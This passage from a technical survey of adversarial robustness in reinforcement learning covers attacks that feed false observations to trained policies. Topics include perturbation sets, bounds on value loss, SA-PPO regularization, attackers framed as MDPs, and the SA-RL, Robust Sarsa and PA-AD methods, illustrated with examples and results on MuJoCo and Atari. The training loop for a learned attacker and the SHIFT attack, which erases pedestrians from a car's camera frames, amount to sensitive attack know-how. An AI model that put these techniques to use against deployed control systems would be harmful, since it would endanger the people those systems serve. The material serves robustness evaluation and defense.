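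A policy's score can also drop sharply when its discounted loss is small. On Hopper at a tolerance of 40, SA-PPO lost at most 30.8 in discounted return, but its score fell from 3,203 to 1,198. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps into the run counts for only 5% of its undiscounted value, so a hopper that falls halfway through loses little discounted return.

The worst-case value itself remains valid, because the definition of an SA-MDP allows any $B(s)$ and the recursion applies unchanged to a box whose size depends on the true state. But these boxes are a poor basis for comparing policies, because each policy gets its own. A policy that depends heavily on a gyroscope faces only small gyroscope errors, whereas a real gyroscope is equally inaccurate whichever policy uses it. Half-widths taken from the sensors' specifications would be better for comparisons. The boxes of Chen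 and colleagues are more useful for finding out which sensors a given policy needs.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the harm a false observation does depends on the agent's state. On open ground an agent may recover from almost any false observation, but on a narrow bridge the same error is fatal. They weaken the attack wherever it would make the task impossible, so that an agent in training can still learn. This is sensible for training, but in an evaluation it would hide the danger, because real sensors do not become more accurate where errors are more dangerous.

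### Attackers that cannot turn at once

A limit that applies separately at each step lets the attacker report a position too far left now and too far right a moment later. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, compare this to a wind that blows hard from one direction and then, one step later, from the opposite one. They add a second limit, on how fast the perturbation can change. If $p_t$ is the difference between the false and the true observation at step $t$, the attacker must satisfy

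$$\lVert p_t \rVert \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert \le \bar\epsilon.$$

The limit $\bar\epsilon$ on how much a sensor's error can change per step is usually a fifth of the budget $\epsilon$. With a budget of 0.075, the attacker needs ten steps to move one sensor's error from $-0.075$ to $0.075$. If $\bar\epsilon$ is $2\epsilon$ or more, it has no effect, because the error can move across its whole range in one step.

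The ordinary attacker can produce every sequence of false observations that the coupled attacker can, so the worst case under coupling cannot be worse than the ordinary one. Yet when Liang and colleagues trained coupled attackers against a WocaR-PPO policy, those with a tight limit of 0.02 did more harm than those with looser limits. This is probably because a smaller space is easier to search, and the attackers with looser limits failed to find an attack that was also available to them. The result is better evidence of how hard it is to train attackers than of which perturbations are realistic.

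Coupling therefore shrinks the perturbation set without changing the measure. Because the attacker's options depend on its previous perturbation, the state in the recursion must include that perturbation, just as it had to include the number of remaining attacks. The worst-case value computed without coupling is still a valid lower bound, though it may be too pessimistic for errors that drift slowly. *TCRL* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that must also limit a safety cost.

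### Changes of meaning

Sun and colleagues argue that $l_p$ balls are too narrow for images. A perturbation of 15/255 to a car's camera image adds visible noise but leaves every pedestrian in place, whereas their attack, SHIFT, can remove the pedestrians.

SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. Sun and colleagues train it on ordinary runs to generate the next frame from the previous four frames and the actions taken. During an attack, two further signals steer each step. One pushes the image toward a frame that makes the victim choose an action with a low $Q$ in the true state. The other pushes it toward frames that a separate network reproduces well. That network is trained to reproduce normal frames and makes larger errors on unrealistic ones.

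The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O continues from the true history, and in the driving example it removes the people at a crosswalk from the observations. SHIFT-I continues from the false frames the victim has already seen, and it can gradually create an imaginary run in which the car has already passed the crosswalk.

Sun and colleagues tested SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I on Freeway against DP-DQN, a defense that uses another diffusion model to clean up the observations. DP-DQN scored 29.0 to 29.4 under three attacks with an $l_\infty$ budget of 15/255, 21.8 under SHIFT-O, and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. SHIFT-I changed the victim's action in 51% of steps, compared with at most 10% for the three $l_\infty$ attacks. The network used to measure realism also made smaller errors on the SHIFT images than on images altered by only 1/255. The game scores are averages over ten runs, and the worst case may be lower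 because SHIFT picks each frame by its $Q$ value and does not plan ahead.

The set of realistic frames is still a perturbation set, although nobody can list its members, so the definition of worst-case value still applies, but a low value means something different. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes superficial perturbations from those that change the information an observation carries about the true state. If any two distinct observations are at least a distance $d$ apart, balls around them with a radius below $d/2$ cannot overlap, so each altered observation within a ball could have come from only one true observation.

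Atari budgets are usually too small to make two different states look the same. At 3/255, an attacker can make two screens identical only if no pixel differs by more than six levels, and moving the ball in Pong changes some pixels by far more than that. A policy that read the screen perfectly would lose nothing, so any loss comes from the network's own errors. In Hopper, where states form a continuum, every budget makes some neighbouring states indistinguishable, but these mostly call for similar torques. But when SHIFT deletes a pedestrian from the image, even a policy that read images perfectly would drive on. A policy's worst-case value at 1/255 therefore doesn't show how it would perform if someone controlled the camera feed.

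## Why policies with similar natural reward can differ under attack

Two policies can face the same perturbation set, have the same natural reward and still have very different worst-case values. The reason lies in what natural reward averages over. Let $d^\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ when its observations are correct, with later steps counting for less. The average discounted return is then

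$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, R(s,a).$$

The policy affects this sum only through what it does in the states it visits, given correct observations. Two policies that act identically in the states they visit therefore have the same natural reward, even if they differ elsewhere. Under attack, the reward also depends on how the policy responds to false observations close to the true ones, and on how well it performs in states it would otherwise never reach.

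### Weak networks and weak plans

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trace failures under attack to two sources, one of which is the neural network. To play Pong, a DQN has to estimate the ball's position and velocity from the pixels. A tiny perturbation can make those estimates wrong even though the ball is clearly visible, because the network's output changes sharply between two nearly identical screens. Ordinary play doesn't reveal this weakness because the altered screen never comes up.

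The other source is the policy's plan. A plan may leave so little room for error that a small mistake about the agent's position ruins it, even if the network reads every observation perfectly.

To isolate this weakness, Zhang and colleagues used a table instead of a neural network. The table stored a separate policy entry for each cell of a gridworld, a small board of cells. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the target, which ends the run, and loses 1 point whenever it enters a trap. The attacker can report any of the four cells next to the agent's true one. The optimal policy reaches the target when observations are correct, but the optimal attacker makes it enter a trap repeatedly. A table has no approximation error, so a better network could not have prevented this.

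Zhang and colleagues give the agent's reward under this attack as minus infinity. This must be an undiscounted total over an endless run, because their discount factor is 0.9, and an agent that lost a point at every step would have a discounted return of $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$.

When the attacker's rule is fixed, finding the agent's best reply means solving a partially observable MDP. Zhang and colleagues used an existing solver to find a policy with eight memory states that earned close to the full reward against the same attacker. The false observations therefore still contained enough information to reach the target, but the original policy did not use it. This result doesn't give the new policy's worst-case value, because the attacker could not adapt to it.

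### Two routes home

A policy can be fragile because it takes the agent close to something dangerous. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that has to walk home. Two policies both get it there safely when their observations are correct, but one keeps well away from a bomb and the other passes right beside it. A slight change of direction is harmless on the first route but can lead the agent into the bomb on the second.

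We can quantify this with a small made-up task. A road has five lanes, numbered 0 to 4, and lane 0 is a pit. The agent starts in lane 2. At each step it advances one column and may shift one lane up or down. It earns 10 points for completing ten columns. If it falls into the pit, it loses 10 points and the run ends.

Each policy aims for a target lane $T$. It moves down if its observed lane is above $T$, up if that lane is below $T$, and straight otherwise. With correct observations, the policies with targets 1 and 3 both earn 10 points.

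Now the attacker can misreport the lane by at most one. The policy with target 1 moves from lane 2 to lane 1, as usual. The attacker then reports lane 2, so the agent moves down again into the pit and loses 20 points because of one false observation. With target 3, the highest lane the attacker can report when the agent is in lane 2 is 3, which makes the agent go straight. The agent therefore never leaves lanes 2 to 4 and still earns 10 points.

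More generally, the attacker has to make the agent move down from lane 1. The highest lane the attacker can report there is $1 + \epsilon$, and the agent moves down only if the reported lane is above $T$. For whole-number budgets, the policy therefore fails exactly when $\epsilon \geq T$.

| Target lane | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
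| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

The rule for target 3 is the rule for target 1 with two added to every lane number. Both policies change their action when the observed lane moves by one, so they are equally sensitive to their observations. They differ only in how far their routes are from the pit.

Testing with occasional random errors would understate this difference. Suppose each reading is one lane too high with probability 1%. The policy with target 1 must then survive nine steps in lane 1, which it does with probability $0.99^9$, or about 91%. Its average reward is 8.3, close to the other policy's 10 points, even though its worst-case value is −10.

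A policy that takes a safe route can also be vulnerable if its network is flawed. Suppose the reported lane can be fractional and both policies round it to the nearest lane. A budget of 0.3 is then harmless to both. Now suppose a flaw in the network for target 3, the safe route, moves the agent down whenever the reported number is between 0.2 and 0.4 above a whole lane. Correct readings are always whole numbers, so the natural reward is still 10. But an attacker can report 2.3 and then 1.3, which puts the agent in the pit after two steps. At this budget, the safe-route policy loses 10 points, while the policy on the dangerous route keeps its 10.

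For a walking robot, the main danger is usually a fall, and posture can affect how easily an attack causes one. Liang and colleagues found that a Walker2d agent trained with their method, WocaR-PPO, learned to lower its body, while an agent trained against a learned attacker jumped on one leg. They consider the jumping a possible sign of overfitting to that attacker. A low stance plausibly leaves more room for error, but videos of a few agents can't establish that it caused the higher reward under attack.

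### How much a change in the actions can cost

If false observations barely change what a policy does, they should not be able to lower its value much. To make this precise we need a measure of how much the policy's action probabilities change. The usual choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D_{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|.$$

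The total variation distance between two action distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. If a car brakes with probability 0.9 after the true observation and 0.7 after a false one, and otherwise keeps going, the distance is 0.2.

Let $D$ be the largest such distance between the policy's actions on any true observation and on any false one that the attacker may show in its place. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues published a bound of the form

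$$\max_s\left[V^\pi(s) - \underline{V}^\pi(s)\right] \le \alpha D,$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the discount factor and the size of the rewards but not on the policy. They gave it as $2\left[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]\max|R|$. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (September 2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the proof had left out a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in one term. The correct constant is

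$$\alpha = \frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Ying, Zhou and colleagues had already derived an expression that simplifies to this constant. It appears in their 2022 paper, *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, in a proof that their own bound was tighter.

The square in the denominator comes from comparing two runs of the policy from the same state, one with true observations and one with false ones, with their random draws matched so that the runs differ as rarely as possible. Until their actions differ, both runs are in the same state and have earned the same reward. At each step, the probability that their actions differ for the first time is at most $D$, so the discounted sum of these probabilities is at most $D(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = D/(1-\gamma)$. Once the actions differ, the attacked run's value can be lower by at most $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)$,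 because every value lies within $\max|R|/(1-\gamma)$ of zero. Multiplying these two limits gives the bound.

The correction is small for the discount factors researchers normally use. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, it raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000. But the original inequality can fail. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step until it makes a mistake, and loses 1 point at that step and every later one. It never makes the mistake when its observations are correct, but makes it with probability 0.1 each time it receives a certain false observation. With $\gamma = 0.5$, its value falls from 2 to about 1.27 under attack. This loss of 0.73 exceeds the original bound of 0.6 but not the corrected bound of 0.8.

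### Why the bound says little about a given policy

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards no larger than 1 in size, every value lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower the value by more than 200. The bound of $20{,}000\,D$ reaches 200 when the distance $D$ is only 0.01, so it adds no information for larger distances.

Very few trained policies have a distance that small. If a PPO policy controls one joint and draws its torque from a normal distribution, the distance stays below 0.01 only if the attacker can shift the mean by no more than 2.5% of the standard deviation. Liang and colleagues note that researchers usually train a policy with random actions for exploration, then remove the randomness for testing. The policy is then deterministic, so if the attacker can change the torque at all, the old and new action distributions don't overlap and the distance is 1.

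Even where the bound is not empty, it doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1% chance of a mistake at each step under attack, the earlier agent, whose first mistake ruins the rest of the run, loses about 100.5 points of value. If a mistake instead changes only that step's reward, from 1 to −1, the same attack lowers the value by only 2 points. The distance is 0.01 and the bound is 200 in both tasks. The formula doesn't include whether the agent can recover, so the bound must also hold when it can't.

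Andam and colleagues also replace the largest distance over all states with an average over the states that the policy visits without an attack. This helps when the policy is sensitive only in states it rarely visits, but it doesn't remove the assumption that the first wrong action may lose all the reward.

Ying and colleagues bring in some information about recovery through what they call the value function range, the difference between the policy's highest and lowest natural values over all states. Writing this range as $\hat{V}$, their bound on the loss is

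$$\frac{D}{1-\gamma}\left(\gamma \hat{V} + 2\max|R|\right).$$

In the task where mistakes have no later effect, all states have the same value, so the range is 0 and the bound is exactly the 2 points the agent loses. In the task where one mistake ruins the run, the range is 200 and the bound is again 200.

A policy that does badly everywhere also has a small range, so a small range is not in itself a good sign. Ying and colleagues say the low-scoring policies in their experiments changed little under disturbed observations because those policies had little reward to lose.

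The range does not distinguish the two routes along the road, either. With correct observations, the policies with targets 1 and 3 both reach the end from every lane outside the pit, so they have the same natural value in every state. The distance is 1 for both when the attacker can misreport the lane by one. Every bound above is therefore the same for the policy that loses 20 points and the policy that loses none. Telling them apart requires following the consequences of the wrong actions from state to state, as the recursion for the worst-case value does.

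### Training the policy to change less

The bound is usually too loose to measure robustness, but it suggests that reducing $D$ can improve robustness, because the loss falls to zero when $D$ does. Zhang and colleagues applied this idea in SA regularization, the penalty used in SA-PPO, which they introduced together with the bound. The penalty measures the largest change in the policy's actions that any observation in $B(s)$ can cause, summed over the states the policy visits.

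The penalty takes different forms for different kinds of policy. PPO usually outputs a mean for each joint's torque and draws the torque from a bell curve around it. Total variation distance is awkward to compute for such curves, so Zhang and colleagues use another measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half this divergence. If the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for joint $i$ is the same in every state, the penalty for one state is

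$$\max_{x \in B(s)} \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\frac{\mu_i(x) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean torque. An attack that shifts one joint's mean by half a standard deviation gives a penalty of 0.125. That guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.25, and the true distance is about 0.20.

A DQN chooses its action deterministically, so the distance is 1 if the attacker can change the choice and 0 otherwise, which provides no useful gradient for training. The penalty for a DQN instead measures how close any other action comes to overtaking the preferred one within $B(s)$, and it stops decreasing once the preferred action leads by a fixed margin.

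Finding the worst observation in $B(s)$ is itself difficult. For PPO, the penalty reaches its minimum of zero at the true observation, so its gradient there is zero and an ordinary gradient search starting from that point would not move. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or use convex relaxation, which computes a guaranteed upper limit on the penalty over the whole set. Minimizing the upper limit is safer because a search may miss the worst observation.

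The bound suggests multiplying the penalty by a constant such as 20,000, but the penalty would then overwhelm the reward. Andam and colleagues note that earlier work generally avoided such constants for this reason. Researchers usually try several weights for the penalty and keep the one that works best.

The penalty directly targets the network's sharp changes but affects the plan only indirectly. On the five-lane road, it would be equally large along both routes, so it would not steer training toward the one farther from the pit. Liang and colleagues therefore give more weight to states where a bad action would be catastrophic, such as those near the bomb.

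A very heavy penalty would favor a policy that ignored its observations. Such a policy happens to work in the road example, where an agent that always goes straight stays in lane 2 and earns 10 points whatever the attacker reports. But a hopping robot needs its observations to stay upright. When Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight to 1.0 on Hopper in their 2021 experiments, the natural reward fell to 1,436, compared with 3,705 for the SA-PPO policy in their main comparison.

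From the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues argue that a smoother network is not enough on Hopper, because no weight they tried let SA-PPO match policies trained against a learned attacker with ATLA. Their results support this claim less clearly than they suggest. Under the most damaging of six kinds of attack, an ATLA policy with memory kept a reward of 1,224, while SA-PPO, which has no memory, kept 1,076. An ATLA policy without memory kept only 976, so memory may account for the advantage.

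Adding the SA penalty to ATLA gives better evidence that the two weaknesses are separate, because all these policies have memory. The penalty raised the reward under the most damaging attack from 716 to 3,765 on Ant and from 2,485 to 4,806 on HalfCheetah, but only from 3,219 to 3,239 on Walker2d. Training against an attacker had evidently left a serious weakness in the Ant and HalfCheetah networks, which the penalty reduced. On Walker2d, either little of that weakness remained or the six attacks did not expose it.

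## Finding the optimal attacker by solving its own decision process

Measuring a policy's worst-case value directly requires finding the most damaging attacker. When the victim is fixed and has no memory, choosing the false observations is an ordinary MDP, so standard MDP methods can find this attacker. In this MDP, the state is the true state of the environment, the action is the observation shown to the victim, and the reward is the negative of the victim's reward.

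### The attacker's MDP

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, and Zhang and colleagues, in 2020, constructed this process in nearly the same way. It has the same states and discount factor as the original task. The attacker's action in state $s$ is the observation $x$ from $B(s)$ that it shows the victim. The victim then takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid x)$, so the probability of reaching state $s'$ is an average over the victim's possible responses:

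$$\hat P(s' \mid s, x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The attacker's reward is the victim's expected reward with the sign reversed:

$$\hat R(s, x) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, R(s, a).$$

The earlier car brakes with probability 0.9 after the true observation and 0.7 after a false one. Suppose braking earns 1 point and driving on loses 4. If the attacker shows the true observation, the car earns $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.5$ points on average, so the attacker gets −0.5. If it shows the false one, the car loses 0.5 points on average and the attacker gets 0.5. The attacker cannot choose the car's action, but showing the false observation triples the chance that the car drives on and reaches the state that follows.

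Zhang and colleagues let the attacker choose any state as its false observation, but give it a large penalty for choosing one outside $B(s)$. The penalty has to outweigh anything the attacker could gain later. If the victim's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an attacker that stays within $B(s)$ always gets a total discounted reward of at least −100, so any penalty larger than 100 is enough. Russo and Proutiere forbid states outside $B(s)$, which leads to the same optimal attacker.

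The attacker wants the highest possible value, so its Bellman equation contains a maximum:

$$\hat V(s) = \max_{x \in B(s)} \Big[\hat R(s,x) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s, x)\, \hat V(s')\Big].$$

Multiplying both sides by −1 turns the maximum into a minimum, so $-\hat V$ satisfies the recursion that defines the worst-case value. That recursion has only one solution, so $\hat V = -\underline{V}^\pi$. Solving the attacker's MDP exactly therefore gives both the worst-case value and an attacker that achieves it.

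### What the attacker has to keep track of

Like any ordinary MDP, the attacker's MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. The attacker gains nothing by choosing at random or remembering the past, because the current true state and the observation it shows the agent determine the probabilities of everything that follows. As long as the run has no fixed end, the attacker also faces the same problem each time it returns to a state.

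McMahan and colleagues extend the construction to attackers that can also alter states, actions and rewards. They split each time step into four parts, one for each thing the attacker may change, and discount each part by the fourth root of $\gamma$. The split also helps in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, a structure that makes some very large problems manageable. The formula for $\hat P$ above multiplies the victim's probabilities by the environment's, so the product is quadratic even if both are linear. With the split, each part involves only one of them, so the attacker's problem stays linear.

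They also solved a small case exactly. An agent has 20 steps to cross a 10 × 10 grid, earning 1 point for reaching the goal and 1 for each later step there, and losing 20 each time it enters a lava cell. The best policy reaches the goal after 18 moves and scores 3. The attacker could misreport the agent's position only in two corner regions of the grid, but the policy's route passed through one of them. The optimal attack reduced its score to −100, equivalent to five entries into lava.

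The argument for a simple attacker requires the victim's response to depend only on the current observation. Suppose instead that the victim acts on the average of its last two readings. The attacker can't predict the effect of a new false reading unless it knows the previous one, so its state must include both the true state and the last reading it showed. A DQN that receives four frames raises the same issue if the attacker can alter each frame only as it arrives, because the input still contains three earlier frames, which may be false.

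A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state $h$, from one step to the next. If the victim uses one, the attacker's state must be the pair $(s, h)$. The attacker still faces an MDP, but a much larger one. McMahan and colleagues show that when the victim's policy is a table listing what it does after every possible history, the attacker's problem grows only polynomially with the size of that table. But with ten possible observations and a memory of five steps, the table already has 100,000 entries.

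In their 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker a recurrent network whenever the victim had one. This attacker can try to infer the relevant information from the run so far, without reading the victim's hidden state. A victim that kept learning during the attack would be harder still, because its changing weights would also be part of the attacker's state.

### Why attacking one step at a time falls short

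In the earlier stop-or-continue task, an attacker guided by $Q$ missed the most damaging plan because it did not look ahead. A five-step task shows how to correct this. Without an attack, the victim takes action a at every step, earning 1 point and staying where it is, for an undiscounted return of 5. The attacker can instead induce action b, which earns 0 and leaves the victim in place, or action c, which earns 1 and moves it to the edge of a drop. At the edge, the victim recovers and earns 1 point unless the attacker disturbs it again, in which case it falls, loses 10 points and the run ends.

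The table gives the value of each action at the first step.

| Induced action | Reward now | Return if no attack follows | Return if attacks follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 5 | −9 |

An attacker that minimizes the immediate reward induces b at every step. An attacker that minimizes the victim's natural $Q$ (the third column) does the same, because $Q$ is computed as if the victim will recover from the edge. Both leave the victim with a return of 0. The optimal attacker induces c, which concedes a point to the victim, and then causes the fall, for a return of −9.

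The attacker guided by $Q$ would also cause the fall if the victim were at the edge, since falling has by far the lowest $Q$ there, but it never brings the victim to the edge. The last column corrects this by assuming that the same attacker also attacks during the remaining steps, inducing b in the starting place and a fall at the edge. With this correction, c has the lowest value.

This correction is one round of policy iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP. Policy iteration starts with any policy, computes its action values, switches to the best action in every state, and repeats until nothing changes. The attacker can start by always showing the truth. The action values for that policy come from the victim's natural $Q$, so the first round produces the step-by-step attack. The second round finds the attack that leaves the victim with −9. Each round either lowers the victim's value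 or leaves it unchanged, so an attack based on an exact $Q$ never helps the victim, but one round is often not enough to find the optimal attack.

Russo and Proutiere express the same point in a formula. The value to an attacker $\nu$ of showing $x$ in state $s$ is

$$\hat Q^{\nu}(s, x) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, Q^{\pi \circ \nu}(s, a).$$

The $Q$ on the right is that of the victim under attack. Step-by-step attacks use the undisturbed victim's $Q$ instead, which is why Russo and Proutiere call them a first-order approximation of the optimal attack.

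The five-step task also shows why the fixed length of a run can matter. The attacker could induce b up to three times before c and still leave the victim with −9. But inducing c on the last step would only give the victim a point, because no time would remain for the fall. An attacker that didn't know the step number couldn't tell these cases apart.

### Learning the attack with SA-RL

Policy iteration needs a table of states, which is not available for a simulated robot. Russo and Proutiere therefore trained a neural network as the attacker. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous actions that trains one network to act and another to estimate $Q$. A final layer shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the budget. They report that these attackers did more damage than gradient attacks on several small control tasks and on Pong.

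Zhang and colleagues followed the same plan in 2021 with PPO and applied it to four MuJoCo tasks. They call the result the "optimal" attack, while later papers, including that of Andam and colleagues, call it SA-RL. The victim's weights stay frozen throughout, and training repeats the following loop:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state $s$ and outputs a perturbation $\Delta$.
2. The program adds $\Delta$ to $s$ and projects the sum into $B(s)$. For an $l_\infty$ ball, this means clipping each number separately. If the budget is 0.075 and the network asks for a shift of 0.2 in one joint angle, the victim sees a shift of 0.075.
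3. The victim acts on the altered observation, and the simulator returns the victim's reward $r$ and the next true state $s'$.
4. The program records $(s, \Delta, -r, s')$ as one step of the attacker's experience.
5. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates the attacker's network to earn more of its own reward.

SA-RL is a black-box attack with respect to the network, because the attacker learns by running the victim and observing what happens, without needing its weights or gradients. During training, however, the attacker does need the true state at every step, the victim's reward, and enough runs to learn from. A manufacturer testing its own robot in simulation has all of these, but an outsider may have none.

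### The simpler attacks

Zhang and colleagues compared SA-RL with five other attacks. The simplest adds uniform random noise within the budget, which shows how the victim performs when the errors aren't adversarial.

Pattanaik and colleagues' critic attack steers the victim toward actions with a low $Q$. The original version computed the gradient as if the false observation were the true state, a detail that Zhang and colleagues corrected in 2020. The attacker should minimize $Q(s, \pi(x))$, where $s$ is the true state and the false observation $x$ affects only the action. Against PPO victims, the attack takes the weaker form used on the Humanoid policy, which minimizes the estimated value of the false observation.

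The maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs no value estimate. It searches for the observation that most changes the victim's action distribution, using the same Kullback–Leibler measure as SA regularization. A large change is not always harmful, and in the five-step task MAD's criterion would not particularly favor c over b.

The Snooping attack, by Inkawhich and colleagues, works without access to the victim's network. Zhang and colleagues recorded 100 runs of the victim, trained a second network to imitate its actions, and computed MAD perturbations on the imitator. They fed the perturbed observations to the real victim, relying on the two networks having similar weaknesses.

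Robust Sarsa, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, supplies the $Q$ that PPO lacks. The victim runs undisturbed while a new network learns to predict its returns. Sarsa is an older learning method named after the five items it uses at each step: state, action, reward, next state and next action. The network minimizes

$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s_i', a_i') - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \text{ near } a_i} \big[Q(s_i, \hat a) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2.$$

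The first sum measures how far the estimates are from satisfying the Bellman equation. The second penalizes estimates that change sharply when the action changes slightly. This "robust" part matters because the attack follows the gradient of $Q$, which may point in a useless direction if the learned function is jagged. The attack then uses the learned $Q$ in the same way as the critic attack.

In the 2020 tests on ordinary PPO policies, adding the second sum lowered the victim's reward from 2,757 to 779 on Hopper and from 2,225 to 914 on Walker2d, but raised it from 716 to 1,036 on Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues therefore try several values of $\lambda$ against each victim and keep the most damaging result.

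Even a perfect version of Robust Sarsa would perform only the first round of policy iteration. It accounts for the lasting effects of a wrong action, such as a fall, but assumes that the victim's observations will be correct from the next step on. In the five-step task, it would choose b.

### Six attacks on ordinary PPO policies

The 2021 comparison covered one ordinary PPO policy for each of four tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies per task and selected the one with median robustness under the earlier attacks. The attackers had the usual $l_\infty$ budget for each task. Each number in the table is an average over 50 runs.

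| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (natural reward) | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Critic | 1,464 | 3,424 | 4,934 | 5,761 |
| MAD | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| Snooping | 2,234 | 2,786 | 3,668 | 1,637 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 268 | 489 |
| SA-RL | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |

SA-RL produced the lowest reward in all four tasks, and Robust Sarsa produced the second lowest. The ranking of the other attacks varied. On Walker2d, for example, random noise reduced reward more than the critic attack did, though the difference is small compared with the spread between runs.

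On Ant and HalfCheetah, SA-RL and Robust Sarsa also caused different kinds of failure. Robust Sarsa stopped the agents from making progress, so they finished with small positive scores, while SA-RL made them run backward and lose points. This is consistent with the limits of a $Q$ that assumes no later attack. One bad action can make a runner stumble, but making it run the wrong way for a whole episode takes a long series of coordinated false observations.

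The differences are smaller on Hopper and Walker2d, the two tasks where a fall ends the run. Once Robust Sarsa makes the hopper fall early, a better attacker can only make it fall sooner or earn less before it falls. The 158-point gap on Hopper is still well beyond sampling noise, but the 250-point gap on Walker2d is only about twice its standard error, so that result is less certain.

For each victim, Zhang and colleagues also trained 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers with different settings and reported the most damaging one, whereas they tried 30 settings for Robust Sarsa. The wider search may explain some of SA-RL's advantage, but it seems unlikely to explain why two agents reversed direction.

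### Why "optimal" is in quotation marks

Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks because the theorem concerns an exact solution of the attacker's MDP, which a trained network only approximates. The reward under an SA-RL attack, like the reward under any attack, is therefore only an upper estimate of the worst-case value. The 636 points on Hopper mean that the policy's worst-case return is probably no higher than about 636, but it could be lower by an unknown amount. Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write in their appendix that the strongest trained attacker determines an agent's true robustness.

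The paper's own results include cases where SA-RL appears to have missed a stronger attack. An optimal attacker could not do worse than Robust Sarsa, apart from sampling noise and the difference between discounted and undiscounted scores. Yet Robust Sarsa reduced reward more than SA-RL did for five of the paper's 28 victims, which include policies trained to resist attacks. One HalfCheetah policy scored 2,709 under SA-RL and 2,170 under Robust Sarsa. Several of these gaps are small enough to be noise. Four of the five victims had recurrent networks, compared with 12 of all 28, as we would expect if memory makes the attacker's problem harder to solve.

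Andam and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap when they attacked Walker2d policies trained with PA-ATLA, a variant of ATLA with a more efficient attacker. The most damaging of 600 SA-RL attackers only reduced the reward from its natural value of 5,781 to 4,701, while Robust Sarsa reduced it to 1,624. Ignoring sampling noise, an evaluation that used only SA-RL, the method with the theorem behind it, would have overestimated the worst-case reward by at least 3,000 points.

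Insufficient exploration is one likely reason for such failures. A learner in the five-step task that starts with random perturbations soon finds that b is better for it than c. It discovers the value of c only if it happens to move the victim to the edge and then disturbs it there. In a real task, the damaging sequence may take dozens of well-chosen observations, and a learner may never produce it by chance. Russo and Proutiere suggest using the victim's gradients, if the attacker has them, to guide exploration toward observations that make the victim choose its least likely action. This speeds up learning but biases it toward step-by-step attacks, so they do it only sometimes.

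The search gets harder as the number of values the attacker must output grows. SA-RL's attacker outputs one for every number in the observation, which is 11 for Hopper, 111 for Ant and 28,224 for a typical Atari input. For Pong, Russo and Proutiere avoided the problem by describing the game by the positions of the ball and the two paddles, but few tasks allow such a short description. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), which introduced PA-AD, warns that training an attacker directly may become intractable when the state space is large, and PA-AD instead does most of its search over the victim's actions.

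## Searching over actions instead of observations

An attacker on an Atari game has 28,224 pixel values to set at every step, but the game accepts at most 18 actions. Changing the pixels can affect the score only by changing which action the victim takes. PA-AD, the attack from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, therefore shrinks the search by having a learner decide how to push the victim's action and a separate optimizer work out the pixels.

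### Every attacker is a perturbed policy

If two false observations give the victim the same action probabilities, the attacker can swap one for the other and nothing else changes. All that matters about an attacker $\nu$ is therefore the combined policy $\pi \circ \nu$, or perturbed policy. Finding the worst attacker means finding the worst policy in the set

$$\{\pi \circ \nu : \nu(s) \in B(s) \text{ for every state } s\}.$$

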